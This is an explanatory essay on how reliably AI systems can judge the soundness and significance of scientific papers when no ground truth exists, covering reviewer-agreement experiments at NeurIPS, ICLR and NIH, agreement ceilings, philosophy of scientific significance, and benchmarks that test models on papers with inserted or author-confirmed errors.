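# How far AI judgements of scientific significance and soundness can be relied on when there is no ground truth

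## What is being judged, and why an answer is often missing

In peer review, scientists assess one another's work before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Reviewers, also called referees, read a paper, often score it, and write a report. An editor then uses the reports to decide whether to accept the paper. In the past few years, researchers and publishers have begun giving parts of this job to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that scores, ranks or assesses scientific work is an AI judge, and its report is an AI review. Some AI judges are agents, which work in many steps and use tools such as search and code.

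One reason for the interest in AI judgements is the volume of papers to review. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and that its editors attribute nearly all of the rise to heavily AI-written manuscripts. The paper also counts 18,054 reviewers and 76,139 reviews for the 2026 round of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

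Suppose an editor has 1,000 submissions and a model that scores each one for soundness and significance. The editor needs to know how far to trust the scores. The natural test is to compare them with ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the model, but nobody has those answers for most of the papers. People therefore compare the model's scores with a reference, such as reviewers' scores, acceptance decisions or later citations, which can itself be wrong.

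### Soundness and significance

Soundness is the degree to which a work's methods, evidence and reasoning support its conclusions. It is also called correctness, rigour or, in some sources, validity. Significance is how much the work matters to its field or to the world if its results are correct. A reader can therefore judge the significance of a claim before knowing whether it is true.

Suppose one of the 1,000 papers reports a blood test that detects pancreatic cancer two years before symptoms appear. This would matter a great deal because doctors usually find this cancer too late to operate. But the researchers drew the cancer samples at one hospital and the healthy samples at another, and the two hospitals stored blood at different temperatures, so the test may be detecting the difference in storage rather than cancer. The paper is highly significant but unsound. Now suppose the researchers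 drop the cancer claim and report only a side experiment, in which they split each healthy sample in two, stored the halves at different temperatures and showed that the readings differ slightly. They used enough samples and the right analysis. The paper is now sound but has little significance, because it interests only a few laboratories that store blood.

Some venues separate significance from soundness in their reviews. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tells its 2026 reviewers that "soundness is distinct from impact" and asks them to assess the two separately. The biology journal eLife uses one vocabulary for the findings (from "useful" up to "landmark") and another for the evidence (from "inadequate" up to "exceptional"). One of its made-up sample assessments rates the discovery of a new way for mammalian cells to move as "fundamental" but the functional analyses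 as "inadequate".

Originality is a further quality, and a paper can be sound and significant without it. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, gives the example of a paper showing that a linear classifier, which can only separate data with a straight boundary, cannot reproduce a curved one. An author can prove this rigorously, and it matters a lot, but it would surprise no reader.

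### How reviewers and models arrive at a score

At ICML a reviewer rates each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, then gives an overall recommendation from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept") and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The authors reply and the reviewers respond. An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then weighs the contribution and recommends that ICML accept or reject the paper.

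The overall recommendation combines qualities that the form rates separately. A 5 means a technically solid paper with high impact on at least one part of AI, or moderate-to-high impact on several. A low overall score can therefore reflect a flawed experiment or a result that was already well known, and someone who sees only the decision cannot tell which.

A short prompt is enough to get the same output from a model. Lu and colleagues wanted to imitate a referee with no skill in writing prompts, so they used three sentences. They asked the model to review the paper for a finance journal, to recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and to score it from 0 to 10 on originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and from 0 to 100 overall. They defined each quality in one line, with significance as the importance of the question and the size of the contribution "if the results are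 correct". They then included the full text of the paper. They used a new session for each paper so that the model could not compare it with the one before.

Other researchers borrow instructions written for people. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) gave the model the guidelines for human assessors in the Research Excellence Framework, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research, then sent it the article's text with the message "Score this article". The prompt in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) likewise uses a four-star scale, on which four stars mean "world-leading" and one star means nationally recognised quality.

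An AI review can leave out scores. AAAI, another AI conference, added one AI review, without ratings or recommendations, to the two human reviews in the first phase of its 2026 round. That avoids part of the difficulty, because an editor can check a specific complaint about a specific table but has nothing to check a significance score of 8 against.

### Four reasons why the answer is missing

Sometimes the answer exists but nobody has checked it. A proof either has a gap or does not, but finding out may take a specialist a week. NeurIPS does not expect reviewers of theory papers to verify every line, and ICML's confidence scale has a level for reviewers who are "fairly confident" but did not check the mathematics carefully. The rules therefore allow a paper to pass review without anyone reading its central proof.

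Other answers do not exist yet. No one can know whether the blood test works in a second hospital until one tries it, or whether a method will influence other researchers until they take it up or ignore it. The wait can be long. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn pointed out in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. A referee looking for better predictions when Copernicus published his theory in 1543 would have found none.

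How important a paper is depends on what a field values. An editor of a cancer journal and an editor of a journal on laboratory methods could give the blood-storage paper very different significance scores without disagreeing about any fact in it. Even one venue can apply several standards. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to look for a new abstraction or progress on an established problem in a theory paper, for use in a real application in a "use-inspired" paper, and for a changed view of an important question in a negative-result paper.

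Finally, the scores may exist but be private. Referee reports at finance and accounting journals are confidential, so, as Lu and colleagues note, no one outside an editorial office can compare a model's verdict with the referees' own. Earlier studies of published articles had the same problem and, according to *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, relied either on public information that reflected quality scores only indirectly or on the private scores of a single author. Access to the referee reports would help, but it would provide a reference rather than ground truth, because the reports record only what two or three referees thought.

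All four reasons for a missing answer apply to the blood-test paper. When a model does badly on a test, it matters which reason is involved, because the remedies differ. More checking would expose the storage problem, and waiting a few years would bring the replication, but neither would reconcile two editors who want different things from a journal.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics comes closest to having an answer key, and AI has recently made much more use of it. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write a proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

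On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are used in aircraft engineering and weather forecasting. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, at which point the equations stop describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a shrinking, stretching vortex whose speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that found the proof, which took about 88 hours from when the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof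 in Lean and verify it.

The Lean check removes the first kind of missing answer: given the definitions in the file, the stated theorem follows. Two questions remain.

A proof that Lean accepts may not prove the intended claim, because the formal statement may not match it. A formal definition of "smooth" could be weaker than the one mathematicians mean. Or a theorem could begin "for every fluid with the following properties" when no fluid has those properties, and Lean would accept a proof of nearly anything about such fluids, since there are no counterexamples. A person who knows the subject has to check the definitions against the problem.

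The force on the fluid shows how much a judgement can depend on the wording of the question. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* left it to mathematicians to say whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the prize's terms. The institute's official description contains four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the prize problem. Statements C and D, the two that OpenAI's system proved, explicitly allow a smooth force, so the theorem answers the question as the institute posed it. Rerunning Lean would not show this; one has to read the institute's description. Statements A and B concern fluids with no external force, and a proof of C does not decide them.

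A Lean certificate also doesn't show whether the theorem matters. Lean would certify a proof of "2 + 2 = 4" in the same way as a proof that solved a Millennium Prize Problem. A mathematician who cares mostly about fluids with no external force may value the forced result less than a colleague who wanted to see any breakdown at all, even if both accept every line of the proof. When OpenAI released ten other results with Lean certificates in the summer of 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same two reservations, that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and must still judge whether the result matters. OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes all the problems as being of substantial interest to mathematicians, which the certificates do not test, and expresses the hope that mathematicians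 will "place them in context".

Most of the editor's 1,000 papers are harder to check against a known answer than this, because they depend on facts that no proof-checking kernel can verify, such as whether two hospitals stored their blood samples in the same way.

### Is significance a fact to be discovered?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether significance is a fact like the boiling point of a liquid. If it is, the editor's model can be right or wrong about it, and the only difficulty is finding out which.

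Kuhn's essay concerns the choice between rival theories, which is a bigger decision than scoring a paper but has a similar structure. He lists five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness, the closest of these to significance, means that a theory discloses new phenomena or new relationships. Each criterion is imprecise. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in the number of circles needed to explain the planets' rough motions, but not in the labour of computing a position. The criteria also conflict with one another. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success counted for more,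 and in Kuhn's view they could differ about that without violating any scientific standard.

Scientists can agree on how theories score against each criterion and still choose different theories, because they weight the criteria differently. If one theory scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, and its rival scores 6 and 8, a scientist who gives accuracy 70% of the weight and simplicity 30% gets 7.5 for the first theory and 6.6 for the second. A scientist who reverses the weights gets 5.5 and 7.4, and chooses the second theory. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) clarifies Kuhn's claim that many methods of choosing are acceptable, each with its own weights, and that nothing singles out one of them. Other methods are still unacceptable, such as one that picks a theory its rival beats on every criterion.

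Okasha also raises the possibility that there is no acceptable method for choosing between theories, which would be worse than Kuhn's problem of having too many. If each criterion is treated as a voter who ranks the theories, theory choice has the same form as an election. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can satisfy four reasonable-looking conditions at once, and a similar result may also hold for science. Okasha thinks the most promising way out comes from another economist, Amartya Sen, who proposed giving the rule more information than rankings, such as scores that can be compared across criteria. Any overall score out of 100 depends on such comparisons, because it implies how many points of significance a point of soundness is worth. Lu and colleagues' prompt gave no instruction on how to weigh the qualities, so the model's training determined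 the weighting, which nobody knows.

In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey argues that scientists' shared criteria are reliable means of arriving at the truth and not only shared values. If he is right, scientists have a reason beyond custom to use them. But he concedes that they still need judgement to decide how much each criterion counts in a given case.

In *Unacceptable Images* and the later chapters of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science seeks significant truths, and that significance always depends on somebody's practical or intellectual interests. He is still a realist about truth, and holds that a chemist's claim about the structure of a molecule is correct or incorrect regardless of who paid for the laboratory. But chemists may have studied that molecule rather than another because an earlier generation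 wanted to protect workers from a hazard, or because a company expects a profit. Even the search for the ultimate constituents of matter rests on a judgement that this question deserves money and talent that could have gone to other questions.

*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) explains why it is hard to define a significant truth as one that leads to further truths. A truth that helps people catalogue trivia is not significant for that reason, so the further truths must themselves be significant, and their significance still has to be explained. Counting truths does not help either, since most inquiries could yield infinitely many. Magnus also gives an example of a question losing its significance. Before doctors knew what caused syphilis, they studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might hold a clue. Once researchers found the bacterium, the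 question stopped mattering, even though the data were as accurate as before.

David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist, was not persuaded by Kitcher's argument. In his review of the book in American Scientist (2002), he recalled long discussions with Richard Feynman about why some scientists kept making important discoveries while others with equal technical skill did not. Feynman's answer was that they chose important problems, meaning problems whose solutions also shed unexpected light on other problems. Goodstein calls the ability to choose them scientific good taste, and thinks that some people have it and others do not.

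Feynman's test does not escape the regress that Magnus describes, because the other problems have to be worth solving too. But it does identify a question of fact that matters to the editor, which is whether a result will help with other problems. The answer is only known later, and a model can forecast it well or badly. Which problems are worth the help is still a choice. A significance score combines the forecast with that choice, and later events can only prove the forecast wrong.

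### Repeatability, validity and correlation

An AI judge can fail in two ways that can't be told apart from a single score. Repeatability, which many sources call reliability, is how consistently the judge gives the same verdict on the same work. Validity is how well its score measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction from the social sciences, where random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity.

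Imagine five papers whose true soundness somebody knows, on a scale from 1 to 5, and two models that each score them twice.

| Paper | True soundness | Model A, first run | Model A, second run | Model B, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Correlation is the usual measure of how well two columns agree. It runs from −1 (one column falls in a perfect line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise together in a perfect line). The calculation takes each score's difference from its column's average, multiplies the two differences for each paper, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the largest total that columns with this much spread could produce. For the truth and model A's first run, the products add up to 8 and the largest possible total is 10,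 so the correlation is 0.8.

An editor who tested only for consistency would choose the worse of these two models. Model A's two runs correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with the truth. Model B gives each paper the same score on every run, so its repeatability is 1, but its scores have zero correlation with the truth, perhaps because it rewards length and the worst paper happens to be the longest.

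Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic error. The mean of model A's two runs correlates with the truth at 0.87, better than either run alone, but the mean of model B's runs is as useless as before. Lu and colleagues scored every paper four times and used the average to reduce random error, but averaging could not by itself show that the scores meant anything.

Correlation ignores the general level of the scores. If five papers deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model that gives them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 correlates perfectly with the truth while rating every paper five points too high. In the finance sample of Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o's overall scores averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. Selective conferences had already accepted these papers, so high scores are no surprise. But an editor who rejected everything below 70, almost five standard deviations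 under the average, would reject practically nothing. Scores like these may still be usable for ranking.

The true values are missing for real submissions, so the editor has to use a reference in their place. Measurement researchers say a new measure has convergent validity when it correlates with one they already trust. Chehbouni and colleagues object that in much of the work on AI judges, researchers correlate a model's scores with human scores without first showing that the human scores measure the right thing. They also cite evidence that models blend separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, so a score for one partly measures another. A significance score could likewise partly measure how clearly the paper is written.

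The editor can measure repeatability in an afternoon by running the model twice on all 1,000 papers. To measure validity, the editor has to compare the model's judgements with something outside the model, and the most readily available reference is the judgement of human reviewers, who often disagree with one another.

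## Measure how far human reviewers agree

Before comparing a model with reviewers, the editor has to find out how well reviewers agree with one another. Two reviewers who read the same paper often score it differently, and then no model can match both. If two groups of reviewers correlate at only 0.5 with each other, a model that also correlates at 0.5 with the first group does as well as the second group, and the editor can't call the model a poor judge on that evidence without saying the same of the second group.

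### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice directly measured how far its reviewers agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees, split the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the necessary expertise, and gave both the same 170 papers. Each committee assigned at least three reviewers to a paper. Four papers dropped out, and the results for the other 166 were as follows.

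| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees made different decisions on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Most of the decisions they agreed on were rejections. Committee 1 rejected half of the 44 papers that committee 2 accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. They assigned each paper twice the usual number of reviewers and split the reviewers at random between two copies of it. Submitting authors knew about the second copy, but reviewers did not. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would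 have disagreed on 35.1%, so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict. The 23.0% slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 26.6%.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for a talk or a highlighted poster and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

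Afterwards, the area chairs and senior area chairs could read the other committee's reviews, and commented on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of their answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in the other 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

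Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each score as the sum of three parts: one shared by all the paper's reviewers, an offset for how generous or harsh the reviewer generally is, and a remainder that is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. When they fitted this model to about 6,000 scores, the parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. Once the offset is removed, half of the variation in scores is subjective, meaning that other reviewers of the same paper do not share it.

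Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, on a logarithmic scale). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. However, a correlation of 0.22 is only weak evidence that they could identify poor papers. The result for accepted papers is also weaker evidence that they couldn't identify good ones than it seems, because those papers had all scored well, and a correlation shrinks when the scores span a narrow range.

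### Grant reviewers and the range of quality

The same effect explains much of a well-known result about grants. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 real applications and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was self-consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Kuhn's problem of weights therefore arose even among people with identical instructions.

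However, all 25 applications had won funding, some of them after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that this puts them in roughly the top 18% of NIH applications. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the applications. If applications and reviewers each contribute a variance of 1, reliability is 0.5. Keeping only the good applications might cut their variance to 0.2, and reliability would then fall to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, even though the reviewers were just as careful as before.

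Erosheva and colleagues then took 2,076 applications from the whole range and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top two-thirds, their estimate dropped to zero, though they picked those applications by the same scores, which exaggerates the drop. Pier's result therefore shows that reviewers could not rank a set of good applications. It does not measure how well they rank applications from the whole range.

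A single reviewer's judgements are not very reliable, even across a full set of applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29.

### What an ICLR acceptance now conveys

The range of quality can also narrow without anybody selecting the papers. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) analysed the first-round ratings for the conference's 2023 to 2027 editions. ICLR had no second committee, so they estimated what one would have decided by comparing the variation among reviews of the same paper with the variation between papers. By this estimate, the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of a paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027.

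They then simulated the 2027 ICLR conference, with its 40,458 papers and a 32% acceptance rate. If new reviewers repeated the process, only 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with 32% if ICLR chose papers at random. A paper in the top tenth by quality had a one in four chance of rejection, up from one in eight in 2023. Quality here means the part of the ratings that a paper's reviewers share, which is the closest ratings alone can get to a true value.

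Until 2025 the reviewers of a given paper disagreed about as much as before, so careless reviewing does not seem to be the cause. Instead, the papers' scores moved closer together. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings between 2023 and 2025, and more papers landed near the cutoff, where ordinary differences of opinion decide the outcome. In 2027 ICLR also had fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with four levels instead of six, and in the simulation these two changes caused most of that year's worsening.

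Reviewers at ICLR agree much more after they have read the authors' replies and talked to each other. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much of this rise could come from reviewers moving their ratings towards one another. They gave each simulated review a final rating drawn from real reviews that had started with a similar rating and a similar distance from the other reviewers' ratings. The simulation added no new information about the papers, yet agreement still rose to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions may correct mistakes, but this can't be determined from the ratings, even when agreement rises.

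Separate committees provide a check, because members of one cannot influence the other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a simulation of NIH review that measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After discussion, agreement within panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

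An editor who measures agreement among referees after they have conferred will therefore overestimate it. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates committee disagreement from ICLR's final scores. When checked against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, its method predicted that committees would differ on 21.9% of papers, but they had differed on 26.6%. Huang attributes the underestimate to the method wrongly treating the reviewers' convergence as a property of the paper.

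### The agreement ceiling

The editor can use the reliability figure to calculate the highest correlation that even a perfect judge could reach with the reviewers. The calculation treats each reviewer's score as the paper's quality plus the reviewer's own deviation, where quality means the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give. A perfect judge reports the quality exactly.

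If quality accounts for half the variance in reviewers' scores, as Cortes and Lawrence estimated, even a judge that scored every paper at its true quality would have a correlation of only 0.71 with a single reviewer. The correlation is the covariance of their scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The reviewer's deviation from true quality is unrelated to that quality, so the covariance equals the variance of quality. Dividing by the two standard deviations leaves the standard deviation of quality over the standard deviation of the reviewer's scores. This ratio is the square root of reliability, the share of variance that quality accounts for, and √0.5 is about 0.71.

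Two reviewers would correlate at only 0.5 with each other, because both deviate. So a model that agrees with a reviewer as well as a second reviewer does has matched a human but still has room to improve.

Averaging several reviewers' scores raises the ceiling because their deviations partly cancel. With three reviewers, the variance of the deviation falls to a third. If quality and deviation each had a variance of 1 for a single reviewer, the average of three has a variance of 1 + 1/3. Quality's share of that is 0.75, so the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. In general, the reliability of an average of n reviewers is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one reviewer (the Spearman–Brown formula).

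That figure is probably too high for NeurIPS. If it were right, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees would correlate at 0.75, but in 2014 they correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence regard 0.55 as consistent with their estimate that half the variance is shared. But that estimate implies a correlation of 0.5 between two single reviewers, and committee averages should correlate more strongly than single scores. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, so some of their agreement may not have reflected the paper's quality. Taking the correlation between committees as the reliability of a committee's average gives a ceiling of √0.55, or 0.74.

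The same arithmetic gives the ceilings for the other references. In the second row, the single-reviewer figure comes from running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards.

| Reference | Reliability, one reviewer | Ceiling, one reviewer | Reliability, average of three | Ceiling, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, from the breakdown of scores | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| NeurIPS 2014, from the two committees | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
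| NIH, full range of applications | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| ICLR 2027, first-round reviews | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The editor can estimate how well the model's scores correlate with quality by dividing their correlation with the referees' average score by the ceiling. If the model's scores correlate at 0.45 with the average of three referees, and the ceiling is 0.74, the estimate is 0.45/0.74, or about 0.61. With a ceiling of 0.87 it would be about 0.52, so it is better to measure the reliability of one's own referees than to use a figure from elsewhere.

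There is also a limit to how often an accurate judge can agree with accept/reject decisions. In the simulated ICLR 2027 conference, 41.5% of the accepted papers are outside the top 32% by quality, and each takes the place of a paper in the top 32%. A judge that picked exactly the top 32% would therefore disagree with the conference's decisions on about 27% of all papers.

All of this depends on some assumptions:

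- Reviewers' deviations are independent of one another and of the paper's quality. Discussion breaks this assumption, and so might several reviewers drafting their reports with the same chatbot.
- Deviations are about equally large for every paper and reviewer. At ICLR this is only roughly true, since slightly more papers get identical ratings from all their reviewers than the model of Arbuzov and colleagues predicts.
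- The papers used to test the model vary in quality as much as those used to measure reliability. An editor who tests the model only on published papers, as Lu and colleagues did, faces a lower ceiling than one who tests it on everything that comes in.
- The judge sees only the paper. A model that has also read the referees' reports could exceed the ceiling by predicting their deviations.

### Different values and shared mistakes

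The derivation counts all disagreement between reviewers as noise. Some of it is, because the same referee might give a different score on another day, but some reflects different values, as with the two editors and the blood-storage paper. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement could be a bad sign if it means the reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. They also found, contrary to their expectations, that reviewers chosen for their expertise in an application's subject disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement. Where values differ, the average score is a compromise between them, and adding reviewers makes the compromise more stable without making it more correct.

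Differences of this kind should affect judgements of significance more than judgements of soundness, and reviewers do seem to agree less about significance. In 2014 NeurIPS also asked reviewers whether a paper could have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, though the yes-or-no format accounts for some of the gap. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications, all of which eventually won funding. They estimate that significance scores would need at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, compared with 12 for overall impact. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, cite a pilot scheme in which reviewers scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact and were more consistent about quality. The editor should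 therefore calculate one ceiling for soundness and another, probably lower, for significance.

Agreement has the opposite weakness, because reviewers can share a mistake. In Cortes and Lawrence's example, two committees that both accepted papers for their number of references would be consistent but useless, like model B. A milder version of this may be happening at the NIH, where Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Possibly they all counted the applicant's earlier grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently whether or not it predicts good research. A model that learned the same shortcut could get close to the ceiling.

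Scoring a model by its correlation with referees can also penalise it for being right. Imagine that three referees read the paper on the pancreatic cancer test, all miss the storage problem, and give the paper high marks for soundness. A model that notices the problem and gives the paper a low mark will correlate less well with the referees than a model that misses it too. To give the first model credit, the editor needs papers whose flaws somebody has confirmed without relying on the referees' scores.

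## Test judgements of soundness on papers with known errors

To test a model on a paper with a confirmed error, the editor asks the model to list the problems it finds and checks whether the known error is among them. The model's sensitivity is the share of papers, out of many tested this way, in which it finds the known error.

Liu and Shah ran an early version of this test in 2023. They altered 13 computer science papers so that each contained one error, and language models found 7 of the 13, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Xi, Rao and colleagues note in *FLAWS* (2025) that GPT-4 struggled when Liu and Shah asked it to review a paper and did better when they asked it to look for errors.

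Human reviewers miss most errors of this kind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials. In one, 221 reviewers at a medical journal found on average two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. In another, 203 reviewers caught on average about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% missed that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In the third, 522 reviewers found on average 2.6 of nine errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine learning conference caught an inserted flaw. A model that finds half of such errors therefore probably does better than a typical referee, although the errors differ between studies.

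Researchers get flawed papers by inserting errors into good ones, collecting papers that their authors withdrew, or collecting papers in which other people confirmed errors after publication.

### Inserting errors

Xi and colleagues built FLAWS, a benchmark of 713 papers with one inserted error each, made from papers that ICML accepted in 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed a paper's main claims and then rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held. The two models produced 13,179 errors in total. Each model then discarded errors that it considered too easy and errors that a fresh copy of it could find when told the paper contained one. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors remained. People checked 118 of the inserted errors and judged 110 to be valid scientific errors.

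Xi and colleagues then let five models mark up to ten passages in each paper. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors, and the other four found between 19.8% and 35.2%. The filters had removed any errors that GPT-5 and Gemini could find in their own work, so the remaining errors are deliberately hard to find, especially for those two. The figures therefore do not estimate how many ordinary errors the models would catch.

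In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), by contrast, the first set of errors was so basic that the models caught almost all of them. Litvak then started deleting information as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The final set had 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, more than any other system, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. For one of them, Litvak had cut a statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion.

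The storage problem in the pancreatic cancer paper would also be an omission if the paper included nothing about how the two hospitals stored their samples. A model would then have to bring up storage without a cue from the text.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong equations, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 63.9% of the machine learning errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1%. With a 978-line prompt that spelled out what to check, the models found 81.1% and 51.1%. Because the prompt made such a large difference, the editor should test the model with the same prompt it will use on submissions.

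Other studies also found that models miss many errors when asked for a general review. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) inserted logical errors into papers and checked whether the resulting AI reviews put more emphasis on soundness. They concluded that the reviewers fail to detect such errors. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) covers 1,445 open-ended AI reviews of 31 papers in which a figure contradicted the text. About 61% of the reviews mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.25% identified the contradiction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of those.

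When errors are inserted, the tester knows what is wrong and can make as many test papers as needed. The developers of AAAI's AI reviews used inserted errors for the same reasons. But nobody knows how closely inserted errors resemble the ones scientists make. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over many categories, whereas real authors may make a few kinds of mistake often and the rest hardly ever. If models are worst at detecting the common kinds, their sensitivity will be lower on real papers than on a benchmark like this one.

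### Papers that the authors withdrew

Withdrawn papers contain errors that scientists really made. WithdrarXiv collects papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, along with their authors' comments on why. The reason was a critical error in 6,018 cases, but many authors wrote only that there were "some mistakes", which is too vague to mark a model's answer against.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, therefore had a model pick out the comments that specified the error, which left 2,190 papers. They then manually removed misclassified cases, repeated versions, non-English papers and comments that looked like a template. They also removed errors a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript, such as bugs in code and unreliable raw data. That left 1,225 papers, and they used 245 of these for testing.

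In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 did best in this test. It could report up to five problems per paper, and in 48.2% of the papers one of them matched the author's stated error. The figure was 39.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 11.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because that model reported no problems in about two-thirds of the papers.

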